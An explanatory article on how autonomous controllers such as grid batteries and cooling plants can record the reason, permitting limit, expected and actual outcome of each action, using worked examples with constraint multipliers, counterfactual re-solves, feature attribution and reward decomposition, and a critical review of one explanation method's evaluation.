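# Explaining and recording each action of an autonomous controller

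## What a controller's action record is

An autonomous controller is a system that reads measurements and issues commands to equipment or another system without a person approving each command. Such controllers run cooling plants, grid batteries, robots and trading desks. Each command, such as a new power level, a valve position or an order to buy, is a control action. An action record stores the reason for one control action, the limit that permitted it, the outcome the controller predicted, the actual result, and the method of measuring that result. Because the decision may have lasted only a fraction of a second, the record is often all that an engineer or investigator can consult later.

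### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. It measures the state of the equipment, decides on an action, issues a command, and measures again. The second measurement shows what happened after the command and is the starting point for the next decision.

In an invented example, a grid battery's controller goes round this loop every 100 milliseconds. At one instant the district's total power draw, or local load, is 46 MW. The district is fed by one line, which is allowed to carry at most 40 MW. The battery is on the district's side of the line, so each megawatt it delivers reduces the flow on the line by one megawatt. Based on price and wear alone, the battery's preferred output is 2 MW. Its stored energy limits its output to 8 MW, and its inverter, which converts the battery's direct current to the grid's alternating current, limits it to 10 MW. At 2 MW the line would carry 44 MW,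 4 MW over its limit, so the controller sets the battery to 6 MW and the line carries exactly 40 MW.

The action that the deciding part of a controller suggests (the proposal) may differ from the one that reaches the equipment (the issued command). *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for the chiller plants of two sites, a university campus and a mixed-use building. The controller had learned from past operating data which actions save energy. At each step it sampled about 100,000 candidate settings, discarded those it predicted would break a constraint, and chose among the rest. The building management system then ran its own safety checks and could alter the choice before passing it on. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes a similar double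 check in Google's data centres. The cloud software checks its choice against constraints that the operators wrote, and the local control system verifies the instructions again when they arrive.

A proposal can be a sensible way to do the task and still be one that should not go through. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose planner proposes to drive at 1.2 metres per second. With a quarter of a second's delay before the brakes act, the robot needs 0.95 m to stop. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 m reliably clear, something has to slow or block the robot, whatever confidence the planner assigned to its proposal. The record needs both the proposal and the command, because the proposal alone would mislead a reader about what the machine did, and the command alone would not show that a check had intervened or how often checks do. The battery's proposal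 depends on whether its decision component accounts for the line limit. If not, the component proposes 2 MW and a later stage raises the figure to 6 MW; if so, the component proposes 6 MW from the start.

A record of a command does not show that the command was carried out. Britain's grid operator, NESO, pays batteries to correct deviations in grid frequency and has to know whether they did. NESO's *Assessment of baseline and meter data approaches for Dynamic Response* (2024) considers and rejects a scheme in which sites would report the instructions sent to the battery instead of measured power. If the controllers were set up correctly, the delivery NESO calculated from such data would always equal the ideal delivery, so the battery would earn full payment whether or not it responded. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes factory trials in which software agents built and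 revised a sorting application. One deployment report from those trials inferred that the system would still detect sensor events while image recognition blocked its main loop, because the controller had issued a stop request to the conveyor, but the request did not show that the belt had stopped.

### How fast controllers act

Cooling is a slow process. DeepMind's system ran its full loop every five minutes, and Luo and colleagues' chiller controller used the same interval. According to Uptime Institute (2025), major data-centre operators already use AI-based cooling optimisation in live operation.

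Batteries are roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster. Energy-Storage.news' *National Grid’s 20MW UK project ‘shows renewables and grid operators’ can work* reports that an earlier British service required a unit to respond within one second of registering a frequency deviation. NESO's current services take performance data up to twenty times a second, or once every 50 milliseconds. These readings are for reporting, not for issuing commands, but they show the timescale on which the operator wants to see behaviour. The invented battery's 100 milliseconds falls between the one-second response limit and the 50-millisecond reporting interval.

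Trading is much faster. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) puts the decision time of high-frequency systems at a few microseconds. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) summarises a study by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, who used 43 days of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015 to time races between firms to act on the same stale price. The average race lasted 79 microseconds, the most common length was 5 to 10 microseconds, and there were about 71,000 races a day. The fastest firms have since come close to the limits of the exchange's hardware. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that around ten participants react to market data in under 2,830 nanoseconds in the most active products, with the exchange's infrastructure accounting for 2,787 of those nanoseconds.

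The same presentation describes some participants who start sending a message when the first bit of market data arrives, read the rest while the message is streaming out, and redirect the message to a discard address if the data turn out to be uninteresting. Part of the reason for such an order arises after the order has begun, which makes the reason awkward to record.

People struggled to review actions live even at the slow end of this range. Google's cooling system began in 2016 by making recommendations that operators vetted and carried out themselves. A five-minute loop yields 288 recommendations a day, and the operators told DeepMind that implementing them took too much effort and supervision. The invented battery acts 864,000 times a day. If reading each record took ten seconds, 100 people would have to read around the clock to keep up, and each would finish a record about 100 actions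 later, too late to intervene.

People can set the bounds beforehand and examine the actions afterwards. Google's operators, for example, define the constraints and can leave AI control at any time. Examining the actions is manageable because one person can read a random sample of one battery record in a thousand in about two and a half hours for each day of operation. But the controller must write a usable record of every action when it acts, because nobody knows in advance which actions will matter.

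### Logs, explanations and audit trails

People use these words loosely, and a plant can easily have one of the three without the others.

A log is an account of what happened. NESO's *Performance Monitoring CSV File Format* (2020, last revised in February 2026) prescribes a good one for batteries. At the higher of its two resolutions, a unit supplies a row every 50 milliseconds, or 72,000 an hour, with the time, the grid frequency, the power level instructed before any frequency response, the measured power and the stored energy. No column records why the unit acted. In the specimen data, a unit goes from 4.8 to 9.45 MW within a tenth of a second, and a reader can only guess the reason from the falling frequency in a neighbouring column. Robot logs can have a similar gap. *LogLook* (2026) describes a system that adds a line to its log for every action a robot arm executes, with the command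 and the gripper's opening and height just afterwards. The line doesn't record whether the arm grasped the intended cube, so the planning model has to infer that from the log and the camera images.

An explanation gives the reason for an action. In the sorting trials of *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, the agents changed their control designs from one application to the next. The documents log the differences but do not explain them, because they do not establish which task requirement or constraint led to any of them. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for software agents, recommends recording both the action and its explanation. Each entry should link the action to the request that triggered it and keep the reasoning along with the event.

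An audit trail is an ordered, protected sequence of action records that someone other than the operator can examine. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a strict version in which new entries can be added only at the end of the log. Each decision's record contains its position in the log, the action, the values that the control layer read, the software versions and the outcome, so an outsider can replay the decision and get the same ruling. The paper's proof of this assumes, among other things, that every consequential action passes through the control layer. The replay takes the proposed action as an input, so it confirms only that the control layer would again allow or refuse that action. Even a complete, unaltered trail may contain no record of why the agent proposed it.

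### Faithful explanations

Suppose the battery's record contains the reason "evening prices were high, so discharging paid." That is a good reason for a battery to discharge, but it is false for this action because the preferred output at those prices was 2 MW.

The usual terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can most easily be plausible but unfaithful when it is written after the event by a separate component trained on human-written explanations. This training teaches the component to write plausible explanations but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation,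 and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be worse than an obviously poor one, because the judge acts on it.

A faithful explanation names what produced the action, so it can be tested. If the line's limit was the reason for the 6 MW command, raising the limit from 40 to 41 MW and recomputing with everything else unchanged will lower the command to 5 MW. With the limit restored, a small change in price leaves the command at 6 MW, as does any price at which the preferred output remains below 6 MW. If price had been the reason, the command would have changed, so that explanation fails. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it. The paper cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that the output of some explanation methods stays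 the same when the model's weights are randomised. Those methods explain nothing about the model, whatever their output looks like. The paper also follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which seems right for controllers too, since an explanation may name the correct constraint but overstate its effect.

How far such tests can go depends on the controller. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly, the proxies researchers use instead rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model. A controller that solves a written-out calculation is much easier to test, because anyone with the inputs can run the calculation again.

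### The five parts of the record

Here is the battery's record as it stands at the moment of the command, with the five parts still blank.

| Field | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | What did the controller have to go on? | Load 46 MW; line limit 40 MW; preferred output 2 MW; stored energy allows 8 MW; inverter allows 10 MW |
| Issued command | What did the controller send? | Deliver 6 MW |
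| Reason | Why 6 MW and not 2 MW? | |
| Permitting limit | What allowed 6 MW, and with how much margin? | |
| Expected outcome | What should happen next, and by when? | |
| Realised result | What did happen? | |
| Measurement method | How does anyone know? | |

The question about the reason is deliberately phrased as a contrast. *2.8 Explainability*, University of Oxford guidance on autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and Kunze, reports a user study that compared several kinds of explanation of a car's behaviour. Participants who learned why the car had not done something else outperformed the other groups in every type of driving event except near misses. They were people judging driving scenes, not engineers reading records, so the result is suggestive at most. But "why 6 and not 2?" is also a more exact question than "why 6?", which leads to the answer about evening prices.

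Existing formats cover different parts of the table. The event record that Or proposes documents permission thoroughly, with entries for the observations, proposal, estimated state, constraints, evidence, decision and fallback, but it has no entry for what happened afterwards. The trace in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) includes the final outcome and records the original proposal, the policy decisions and any human intervention separately, but it has no prediction to compare the outcome with. *JARVIS* (2026), which describes an agent that designs, builds and tests circuit boards, comes closest to covering the whole table. Before any action whose result is uncertain, the agent must write down its goal, its exact plan, the expected result, the condition for stopping and the state of the bench, and the software blocks the action until it has. Afterwards the agent records the outcome, which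 may be "unverified", and labels every fact it learns with its origin, such as a particular measurement or a page of a manual.

The order in which items are recorded matters as much as which items are recorded. An expectation written after the result arrives is useless as a test. Someone at a laboratory bench has time to write the expectation first, but a controller taking ten actions a second has to write it automatically, from numbers it has already computed.

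### Who reads the records

The operator on shift only needs to know whether the unit is available, whether it is delivering, and how much capacity it has left, but needs to know immediately. NESO's control room wants to see its contracted units live so that it can compensate when one fails to deliver. It relies on operational metering that arrives once a second, which is one reading for every ten actions of the invented battery. That is enough to notice a dead unit but far too coarse to reconstruct a fault. NESO also finds one-second data too coarse for investigating events, and wants twenty readings a second.

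An investigator usually has many questions about a short period that has already passed. Omeiza and Kunze say an autonomous vehicle should be able to account for what it perceived, what it planned and what it did. They also quote a recommendation from Britain's National Physical Laboratory to store key data streams from before, during and after an accident. The period before is the hardest to record, because a controller that starts recording at impact has missed it. Insurers want much of the same data for a different purpose.

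An engineer asks more about the controller than about the event, for example whether a software change would have altered the action. Answering that requires the exact inputs and the software version. The engineer also needs to see the proposal and the command separately, because comparing them shows how often the safety check steps in. A check that steps in every few seconds suggests a badly tuned controller, even if no limit is ever broken.

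Regulators and auditors are the furthest from the plant. Besides any records the law requires, they need evidence that the controller's actions stayed within their limits over months of operation, in a form the operator could not have altered unnoticed. They also need basic facts that insiders take for granted, such as what kind of controller it was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards its actions bring, until a public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. Yet Luo and colleagues, several of them from Google and DeepMind, write that their own reinforcement-learning algorithm resembles the one in those data centres. If specialists cannot settle this from the published papers, an inspector cannot settle it from a spreadsheet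 of setpoints, so the record should name the control method and its version as well as the megawatts.

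## The reason for an action when the controller solves an explicit problem

Some controllers choose each action by solving a written-out optimisation problem: they look for the cheapest action that satisfies a list of constraints.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC), which refineries and chemical plants use widely, repeats four steps:

1. The controller measures the present state of the equipment and collects forecasts of whatever will disturb it, such as the weather.
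2. Using a model of the equipment, it predicts where different sequences of actions would lead over the coming minutes or hours.
3. It picks the sequence with the lowest total cost that keeps every predicted state within the constraints.
4. It carries out only the first action of that sequence, then measures again and solves a fresh problem.

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse at 22 °C with an upper limit of 25 °C. Without cooling, forecast sunshine would heat it to 28 °C three steps later, so the controller starts cooling now. A thermostat would not start cooling until the temperature passed 25 °C.

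The conditions in the greenhouse at that moment don't explain the cooling. An inspector who finds a reading of 22 °C, a limit of 25 °C and the cooler running could reasonably suspect a fault. The record therefore needs to include the forecast that the controller used, because a newer forecast soon replaces it. It also needs to include the rest of the planned sequence, because the first action was the cheapest choice only in combination with the actions planned after it.

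Industrial problems are much larger. *Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) describes controllers that adjust tens to hundreds of variables in two stages. The first stage finds the most economical steady targets by solving a linear program (LP), a problem whose cost and constraints are all straight-line functions, and the second moves the plant towards them. A small disturbance can change which constraints restrict the solution, and so change the whole strategy from one cycle to the next. Staff who ask "why is the LP cutting feed rate?" often have to search large tables, and operators who get no satisfactory answer may switch the controller off.

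### The price of a constraint

The battery's problem is small enough to solve by hand. Let u be its output in megawatts, and let the cost be the square of the distance from the preferred 2 MW. The controller then has to minimise (u − 2)² subject to

- 46 − u ≤ 40, the line limit, and
- u ≤ 8, the limit from stored energy.

The inverter's limit of 10 MW drops out because 8 MW is stricter.

The standard tool for reading a reason from such a problem is the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) multiplier, a number attached to each constraint that gives its price: how fast the lowest achievable cost falls as the constraint loosens. To find the multipliers, add each constraint to the cost, weighted by its multiplier:

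L = (u − 2)² + λ₁(6 − u) + λ₂(u − 8)

Here 6 − u ≤ 0 is the line limit rearranged. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* lists four conditions for a solution: the action must satisfy the constraints, the multipliers must not be negative, any constraint with room to spare must have a multiplier of zero, and the derivative of L with respect to u must be zero. The last condition gives 2(u − 2) − λ₁ + λ₂ = 0. At u = 6 the storage limit has 2 MW to spare, so λ₂ = 0 and λ₁ = 8. The problem is convex, meaning roughly that its cost is bowl-shaped and its permitted region has no gaps or dents, so an action that meets all four conditions is the best one.

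Re-solving with other line limits shows how good the price is as a guide.

| Line limit | Action | Actual cost | Cost estimated from the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 MW | 7 MW | 25 | 24 |
| 40 MW | 6 MW | 16 | 16 |
| 41 MW | 5 MW | 9 | 8 |
| 44 MW | 2 MW | 0 | −16 |

One extra megawatt of line capacity saves 7, close to the estimated 8, but four extra megawatts save only 16, half the estimated 32. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that the actual cost in a convex problem is never lower than the estimated cost. The multiplier's estimate is therefore the most that loosening a limit can save and the least that tightening it can add to the cost.

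The multiplier identifies what forced the battery up to 6 MW. The storage limit permitted 6 MW, but it had room to spare, so its multiplier is zero. A record that listed only constraints with positive multipliers would omit the storage limit, so that limit needs a separate entry.

A multiplier also depends on the cost function. If the battery's cost were |u − 2| instead of (u − 2)², the battery would still deliver 6 MW, but the line limit's multiplier would be 1. The record should therefore identify the cost function and its version along with the multiplier. Comparing multipliers across constraints is also risky because their units can differ. One may be in cost per degree and another in cost per bar of pressure, so the larger number may not belong to the more important limit.

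A correct list of shadow prices doesn't show an operator which piece of equipment is holding which limit. Siang and O'Connor split each shadow price into contributions from the inputs that are free to move. In their worked example, two outputs are at their limits and two inputs are free. The first output's shadow price, about −56, is the sum of −81 from the first input and +25 from the second (the minus sign marks an upper limit), so the first input is clearly holding that output down. The second output's shadow price comes almost equally from both inputs, at 1.02 and 0.94. A matching step then assigns one input to each output, pairing the second input with the second output. An operator can use this assignment, but it doesn't show that the two inputs contributed almost equally to the second output's shadow price.

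### Solving the problem again

A more direct way to check a supposed reason is to change the problem and solve it again (a counterfactual re-solve), as in the earlier test that raised the line limit to 41 MW. With the line limit removed altogether, the battery would deliver 2 MW. Without the storage limit, it would still deliver 6 MW. The line limit is therefore a reason for the action and the storage limit is not. In the greenhouse, an engineer can remove the 25 °C limit three steps ahead and see whether the cooling still starts now. Naagarajan and colleagues state the general rule that a constraint was a cause of the action if the action is no longer optimal once the constraint is removed.

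Another test is to remove the action and see what would have happened. With the battery at zero, the line would carry 46 MW, 6 MW over its limit, so some action was necessary. But this test is easy to misread, because an action can prevent an overload even if the controller chose it for other reasons. Suppose the load is only 41 MW. The battery delivers its preferred 2 MW and the line carries 39 MW. Without the action, the line would carry 41 MW and exceed its limit. Removing the line limit, unlike removing the action, shows that the controller would have chosen the same output anyway, so price and wear account for the whole action.

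People affected by an action often ask what would have had to be different for the controller to do something else. For example, the line limit would have had to be 42 MW for the battery to deliver 4 MW. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) extended these explanations from AI models to linear optimisation. They can take a long time to compute when decisions must be in whole units. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) reports that computing the best explanations took a few hours for packing problems with up to 40 items.

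A plain re-solve takes about as much computation as the original solution and must be repeated for each suspected constraint, which is practical for small problems. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) covers controllers that solve their problem around a million times a second, so a battery controller that acts every 100 milliseconds has plenty of time for a second solution. A large plant can store the inputs and re-solve the problem later.

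To avoid repeated solving, Lee and Mitrai (2026), in *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems*, trained a neural network to predict the solver's answers for a simulated chemical reactor and then applied an explanation method to the network. In the test case they examined, the network's predicted flow rates were off by 2.4% on average, and explaining one action took about two seconds. For the first action, the limit on how fast the flow could fall was binding, but the explanation ranked it below the limit on how fast the flow could rise, which had no effect. Both were among its five most important connections. Lee and Mitrai acknowledge that their method explains the network, not the solver. Wherever the original problem is available, re-solving it is the better check because it tests the calculation that produced the action. Lee and Mitrai also point out that no "correct"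 explanation exists to compare against. That may be true of a complete explanation, but there is a definite answer to whether a given limit changed the action.

### Where multipliers mislead

If the load rose to 49 MW, the battery's problem would have no solution, because the line would need 9 MW from a battery that can supply only 8. The controller must still send a command, so engineers often make a limit soft, meaning the controller may exceed it at a penalty. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* calls this a common way to keep the problem solvable when disturbances occur.

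Suppose the battery's controller pays a penalty for each megawatt above the line limit, with the load back at 46 MW. At a penalty of 10, the battery still delivers 6 MW. At a penalty of 4, it delivers only 4 MW and the line carries 42 MW, because each further megawatt from the battery would cost more than the penalty it avoids. The battery delivers the full 6 MW only if the penalty is at least 8, which is the multiplier from the original problem. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) states generally that a penalty of this form reproduces the hard-constrained solution if its weight is at least as large as the multiplier. With a lower weight, "the line limit required it" would be a false reason, since the controller planned to exceed the limit. The record should give the penalty weight and the predicted excess.

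A soft limit may also have no multiplier to report. In the greenhouse of Naagarajan and colleagues, the comfort limits are smooth penalties inside the cost function, and only solving the problem again can show whether one of them drove an action. Conversely, a number called a multiplier may not measure how much the objective would improve if the limit were relaxed. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested learned building controllers whose training software raises a multiplier while the comfort limits are being broken. Some training episodes began outside the limits, which made some violation unavoidable, and in all ten runs the multiplier climbed to its cap of 100. A log of that value would record the cap a programmer chose, not the effect of the comfort limits on the objective.

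The price interpretation can also fail when the problem is not convex. Suppose the battery can deliver only 0, 3, 6 or 9 MW. It delivers 6 MW, and would still do so if the line limit rose by 1 MW, because 3 MW would be too little. The limit's marginal price is therefore zero. But if the engineer removes the limit and solves again, the output drops to 3 MW, which shows that the limit was a reason for the action. In smooth non-convex problems, the solver may return a solution that is the best only among nearby solutions. Solving again without a constraint can then give a very different solution, and the action changes for reasons unrelated to the missing constraint. Starting the second search from the first solution reduces this risk.

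Both methods fail when constraints tie. Suppose a contract also obliges the battery to deliver at least 6 MW. The line limit already imposes the same requirement, so any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 8 satisfy the conditions, such as 8 and 0, 4 and 4, or 0 and 8. For equality constraints, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) guarantees unique multipliers only if the constraints' gradients are linearly independent, and here the two gradients are identical. The recorded split therefore depends on the solver. Re-solving with one constraint removed at a time doesn't reveal the reason either, because the battery stays at 6 MW whichever one is removed. The output falls to 2 MW only when the engineer removes both.

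An action can also meet a limit exactly without being forced by it. At a load of 42 MW, the preferred 2 MW brings the line to exactly its 40 MW limit, and the multiplier is zero. Naagarajan and colleagues count such cases, 3–5% of their convex scenarios, as failures of multiplier-based detection. But zero is the right value for a record of reasons, because the controller would have done the same without the limit.

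### Hierarchical Causal Abduction

Hierarchical Causal Abduction (HCA), which Naagarajan and colleagues published in May 2026, turns these techniques into explanations in ordinary language. It needs access to the controller's problem and constraints, and draws on three kinds of evidence:

- **Physics.** A hand-built graph records which quantities raise or lower which others. Sunshine raises the greenhouse temperature, for example, and ventilation lowers it.
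- **Optimisation.** Multipliers identify the binding constraints where limits are hard, and re-solves confirm them. Where limits are soft, re-solves do all the work.
- **History.** An algorithm called PCMCI searches three months of past data for delayed effects, such as heating that follows a drop in outdoor temperature two hours earlier.

The software then tests five possible explanations in this order and keeps the first that the evidence supports: a safety constraint was active, the cheaper alternatives were infeasible, the action prevents a predicted violation, the action saves money, or the action fits past patterns. A language model, GPT-4o, writes up the result.

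The order in which HCA tests for reasons can produce a wrong one. In the 41 MW case above, the battery acts on price alone. But HCA checks whether removing the action would cause a violation before it considers economics, so it would apparently give the line limit as the reason. Another passage of the paper classifies any action without an active constraint as economic, which would give the right reason.

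In the paper's showcase, a greenhouse controller turns on the heating at 05:30 on a cold morning. LIME, a general method that attributes a model's output to its current inputs, gives the explanation that it is cold inside and out. HCA's explanation is that without heating the temperature would fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30 and violate "the minimum safety constraint (18°C)". This is much more informative, but the paper's description of the greenhouse gives 14 °C as the hard safety limit and 18 °C as the bottom of the comfort range, a soft limit. HCA's explanation therefore presents a preference as a safety requirement, which is a serious mistake in a record meant to show why a controller acted. The mistake is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that HCA's failures are errors of emphasis and never of fact.

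### How well the evidence supports HCA

The evaluation covers a simulated greenhouse, a building's heating and cooling, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in chemical engineering. The paper describes the chemical data as real, although the dataset it cites has "simulation data" in its title. The main measure, answer correctness, scores how closely an explanation matches a reference explanation that people prepared. The other measure below is the paper's column F.

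| | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCA, answer correctness | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| HCA without the physics graph | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
| HCA without PCMCI | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| HCA without multipliers | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| Best competing method | 0.357 | 0.324 | 0.378 |
| HCA, column F | 0.312 | 0.000 | 0.092 |

The headline improvement of 53% over LIME comes from the greenhouse. In the chemical process, the improvement is 14% over LIME and only 7% over the best competitor. The abstract also claims that every source of evidence is essential, with losses of 32–37% when any one is missing, but those figures also come from the greenhouse. The losses are as large or larger in the building, but in the chemical process they are 3–4%, and removing PCMCI raises the score slightly. Naagarajan and colleagues report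 this exception in the body of the paper. It suggests that the historical patterns add nothing in the chemical process that the other two sources lack.

The paper's second headline figure is answer correctness of about 0.88 after two or three days of calibration, which means choosing, for each plant, how large a multiplier must be to count as a sign of a binding constraint. On data held back from the tuning, calibration raised the building's score from 0.394 to 0.894 and the chemical process's from 0.406 to 0.880. The greenhouse's comfort limits have no multipliers, so it has no such thresholds to calibrate, and the paper reports no calibrated score for it. Yet the paper repeatedly compares its 0.478 with 0.88, as if calibration could raise one to the other. The scores also may not all come from the same set-up, since the paper elsewhere gives 0.61 for HCA without PCMCI, which matches none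 of the three values in the table.

Column F is faithfulness, which the paper defines as the share of an explanation's statements that the current state or the multipliers support. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word differently, to mean accuracy about what produced the output. Under the paper's definition, a list of sensor readings scores perfectly, but "cooling started because 28 °C is forecast" gets no credit because no current reading shows it. One baseline built for the study scores 1.000 on F in the building but only 0.194 on answer correctness.

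Naagarajan and colleagues use this to defend HCA's low F scores, and the defence is sound for forecasts. It does not fully explain the 0.000 in the building, where the limits are hard and a statement that cited a multiplier would count as supported. The paper does not explain that result separately. Most likely, the uncalibrated thresholds missed the building's binding constraints, so the software had no multipliers to cite. The large gain from calibration is consistent with this. A better measure would also count a statement as supported if it agreed with the stored forecast or with the result of solving the problem again.

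Answer correctness also has a weakness, because agreement with a human reference shows that an explanation resembles what a knowledgeable person would write, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The paper's failure analysis is more informative. It shows that HCA sometimes describes a preventive action as a reaction to present conditions, although the method was designed to explain preventive actions. Misattribution rates are up to 45% in the greenhouse, 30% in the chemical process and 15% in the building. Naagarajan and colleagues attribute these errors to PCMCI giving recent changes more weight than forecasts, especially for rare events such as cold snaps.

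The language model may do more than put finished reasoning into words, although the paper describes that as its only role. In a test on 67 greenhouse scenarios, the first cause named was correct 71% of the time when the text came from a fixed template and 90% of the time when it came from GPT-4o. If the wording stage changes which cause comes first, a reviewer has to check that stage too.

Seven experts, four of them control engineers, gave 155 ratings of the explanations on a five-point scale. The averages were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. The experts barely agreed on accuracy, with an agreement score of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When asked which method better identified the root cause, they preferred HCA to LIME in 68% of comparisons and to SHAP, a method similar to LIME, in 71%. These results are reasonable evidence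 that people find HCA's explanations better than the alternatives, but weak evidence that the explanations are true.

In one of the paper's timing tests, generating an explanation took 8.3 seconds on average, including 7.1 seconds for the language model. The hypothetical battery would act 83 times in that interval. Its controller can store the inputs, the forecast, the solution, the multipliers and the software version with each action, and generate a prose explanation only when someone asks for it. For the 6 MW command, the reason entry would be "line limit 40 MW, multiplier 8; without this limit, 2 MW".

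## The reason for an action when the controller is a learned model

Suppose the battery's owner replaces the optimiser with a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator. During training, a reward function deducted points for straying from the preferred output and for overloading the line, and the training software adjusted the network's weights until it produced high-scoring actions. The trained network, called a policy, maps observations to an action. It takes in the load, the price and the stored energy, performs many multiplications and additions, and returns 6 MW.

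That calculation contains no reason for the action. An optimiser includes the line limit as an explicit constraint with a multiplier, but the policy may not even receive the limit as an input. If the limit stayed at 40 MW throughout training, the network could learn to deliver the amount by which the load exceeds 40 MW without storing the figure 40 in any single weight. The reward function would explain the behaviour, but it is used during training and doesn't run when the policy acts. A different network, trained only to sell at times of high demand, might also return 6 MW at that instant.

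Zou, Perrusquia Guzman and Guo (2024), in *Explaining data-driven control in autonomous systems*, similarly argue that explanations that only relate inputs to outputs lack depth, because a learned policy depends on factors hidden in its training data. Their method also learns a model of how the system's state responds to actions, which lets an engineer construct counterfactual explanations. They tested it in simulation. Engineers have several other substitutes for the missing reason, and each fails in a different way.

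### Feature attribution

Feature attribution scores each input's influence on the output. LIME repeatedly makes small changes to the inputs, runs the policy each time, and fits a linear model to the results. SHAP divides the difference in output between the actual case and a reference case among the inputs, averaging over every order in which the inputs could switch from reference to actual values. Saliency methods often use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes.

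Suppose the battery's network does receive the line limit and has learned exactly the correct rule, which is to deliver the load minus the limit, but never less than 2 MW or more than 8 MW. For the 6 MW action, LIME with small changes to the inputs gives weights of +1 for the load, −1 for the limit and 0 for the price. An engineer would find that accurate and useful. SHAP's values depend on the reference case.

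| Reference case | Output there | Credit to load | Credit to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load 38 MW, limit 40 MW | 2 MW | +4 | 0 |
| Load 38 MW, limit 50 MW | 2 MW | +2 | +2 |
| Load 46 MW, limit 50 MW | 2 MW | 0 | +4 |

Each row is a correct answer to a different question. Engineers commonly take the reference from past operating data, and if the limit was always 40 MW in those data, SHAP assigns it a value of zero. If the record shows "line limit: 0" without the reference case, an inspector would conclude that the line had no effect on the action.

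Gradients mislead where small changes in an input don't change the output. At a load of 50 MW the policy returns 8 MW, the most that the stored energy allows, and would return the same at a slightly higher or lower load. The load's saliency is therefore zero, although the high load is the reason that the battery isn't idling at 2 MW. LIME has trouble with correlated inputs. If the network also receives the measured flow on the line, varying the load while keeping the flow constant creates situations that never occurred in training, and the network's outputs in them are a poor guide to how it behaves in real ones.

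Computing a gradient takes about as much computation as a few runs of the policy. LIME with 1,000 altered inputs takes 1,000 runs per action, or 10,000 runs a second for the battery. Exact SHAP scores for 20 inputs require over a million combinations, so software usually samples them, and two calculations for the same action may then give different scores. Attributions, like prose explanations, can be computed later, when someone asks for them. Even a perfect attribution identifies only which measurements mattered, not the action's purpose.

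### Reward decomposition

Many learned controllers choose the action with the highest Q-value. An action's Q-value is the total reward the controller predicts if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. If one action has a Q-value of −16 and another has −40, a reader can tell which the controller rates higher, but not why. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split the reward into named types and train a separate Q-value for each.

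The battery's reward has two terms. The energy term is minus the square of the distance from the preferred 2 MW, and the line term is −10 for each megawatt above the line limit. The comparison below counts only the immediate reward.

| Action | Line | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 MW | 0 | −16 | −16 |
| 2 MW | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Difference | +40 | −16 | +24 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. In general, for actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, the entry for reward type c is

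Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

The battery delivers 6 MW because the 40 points it saves on the line outweigh the 16 it loses on energy. This explanation holds only for the two actions being compared. When 6 MW is compared with 7 MW, the line term is zero and the energy term is +9, so energy is the reason the battery doesn't deliver more. A record of an action therefore has to name the alternative action it was compared with.

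With a dozen reward types, the table becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Suppose 6 MW also earns 3 points for supporting grid frequency and loses 5 for heating the inverter. The disadvantages now total 21. The line's 40 points alone exceed that, so the explanation omits the frequency bonus. A matching rule keeps only the disadvantages needed to show why the listed advantages are necessary. Here that is energy alone, so the reader again sees line +40 against energy −16.

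This takes almost no extra computation when the controller acts, because it has already computed the components and only has to subtract them. But engineers have to split the reward into components before training starts. They could instead fit component values to a finished policy, but those values would only describe the reward the policy is likely to receive and would not be used to choose its actions.

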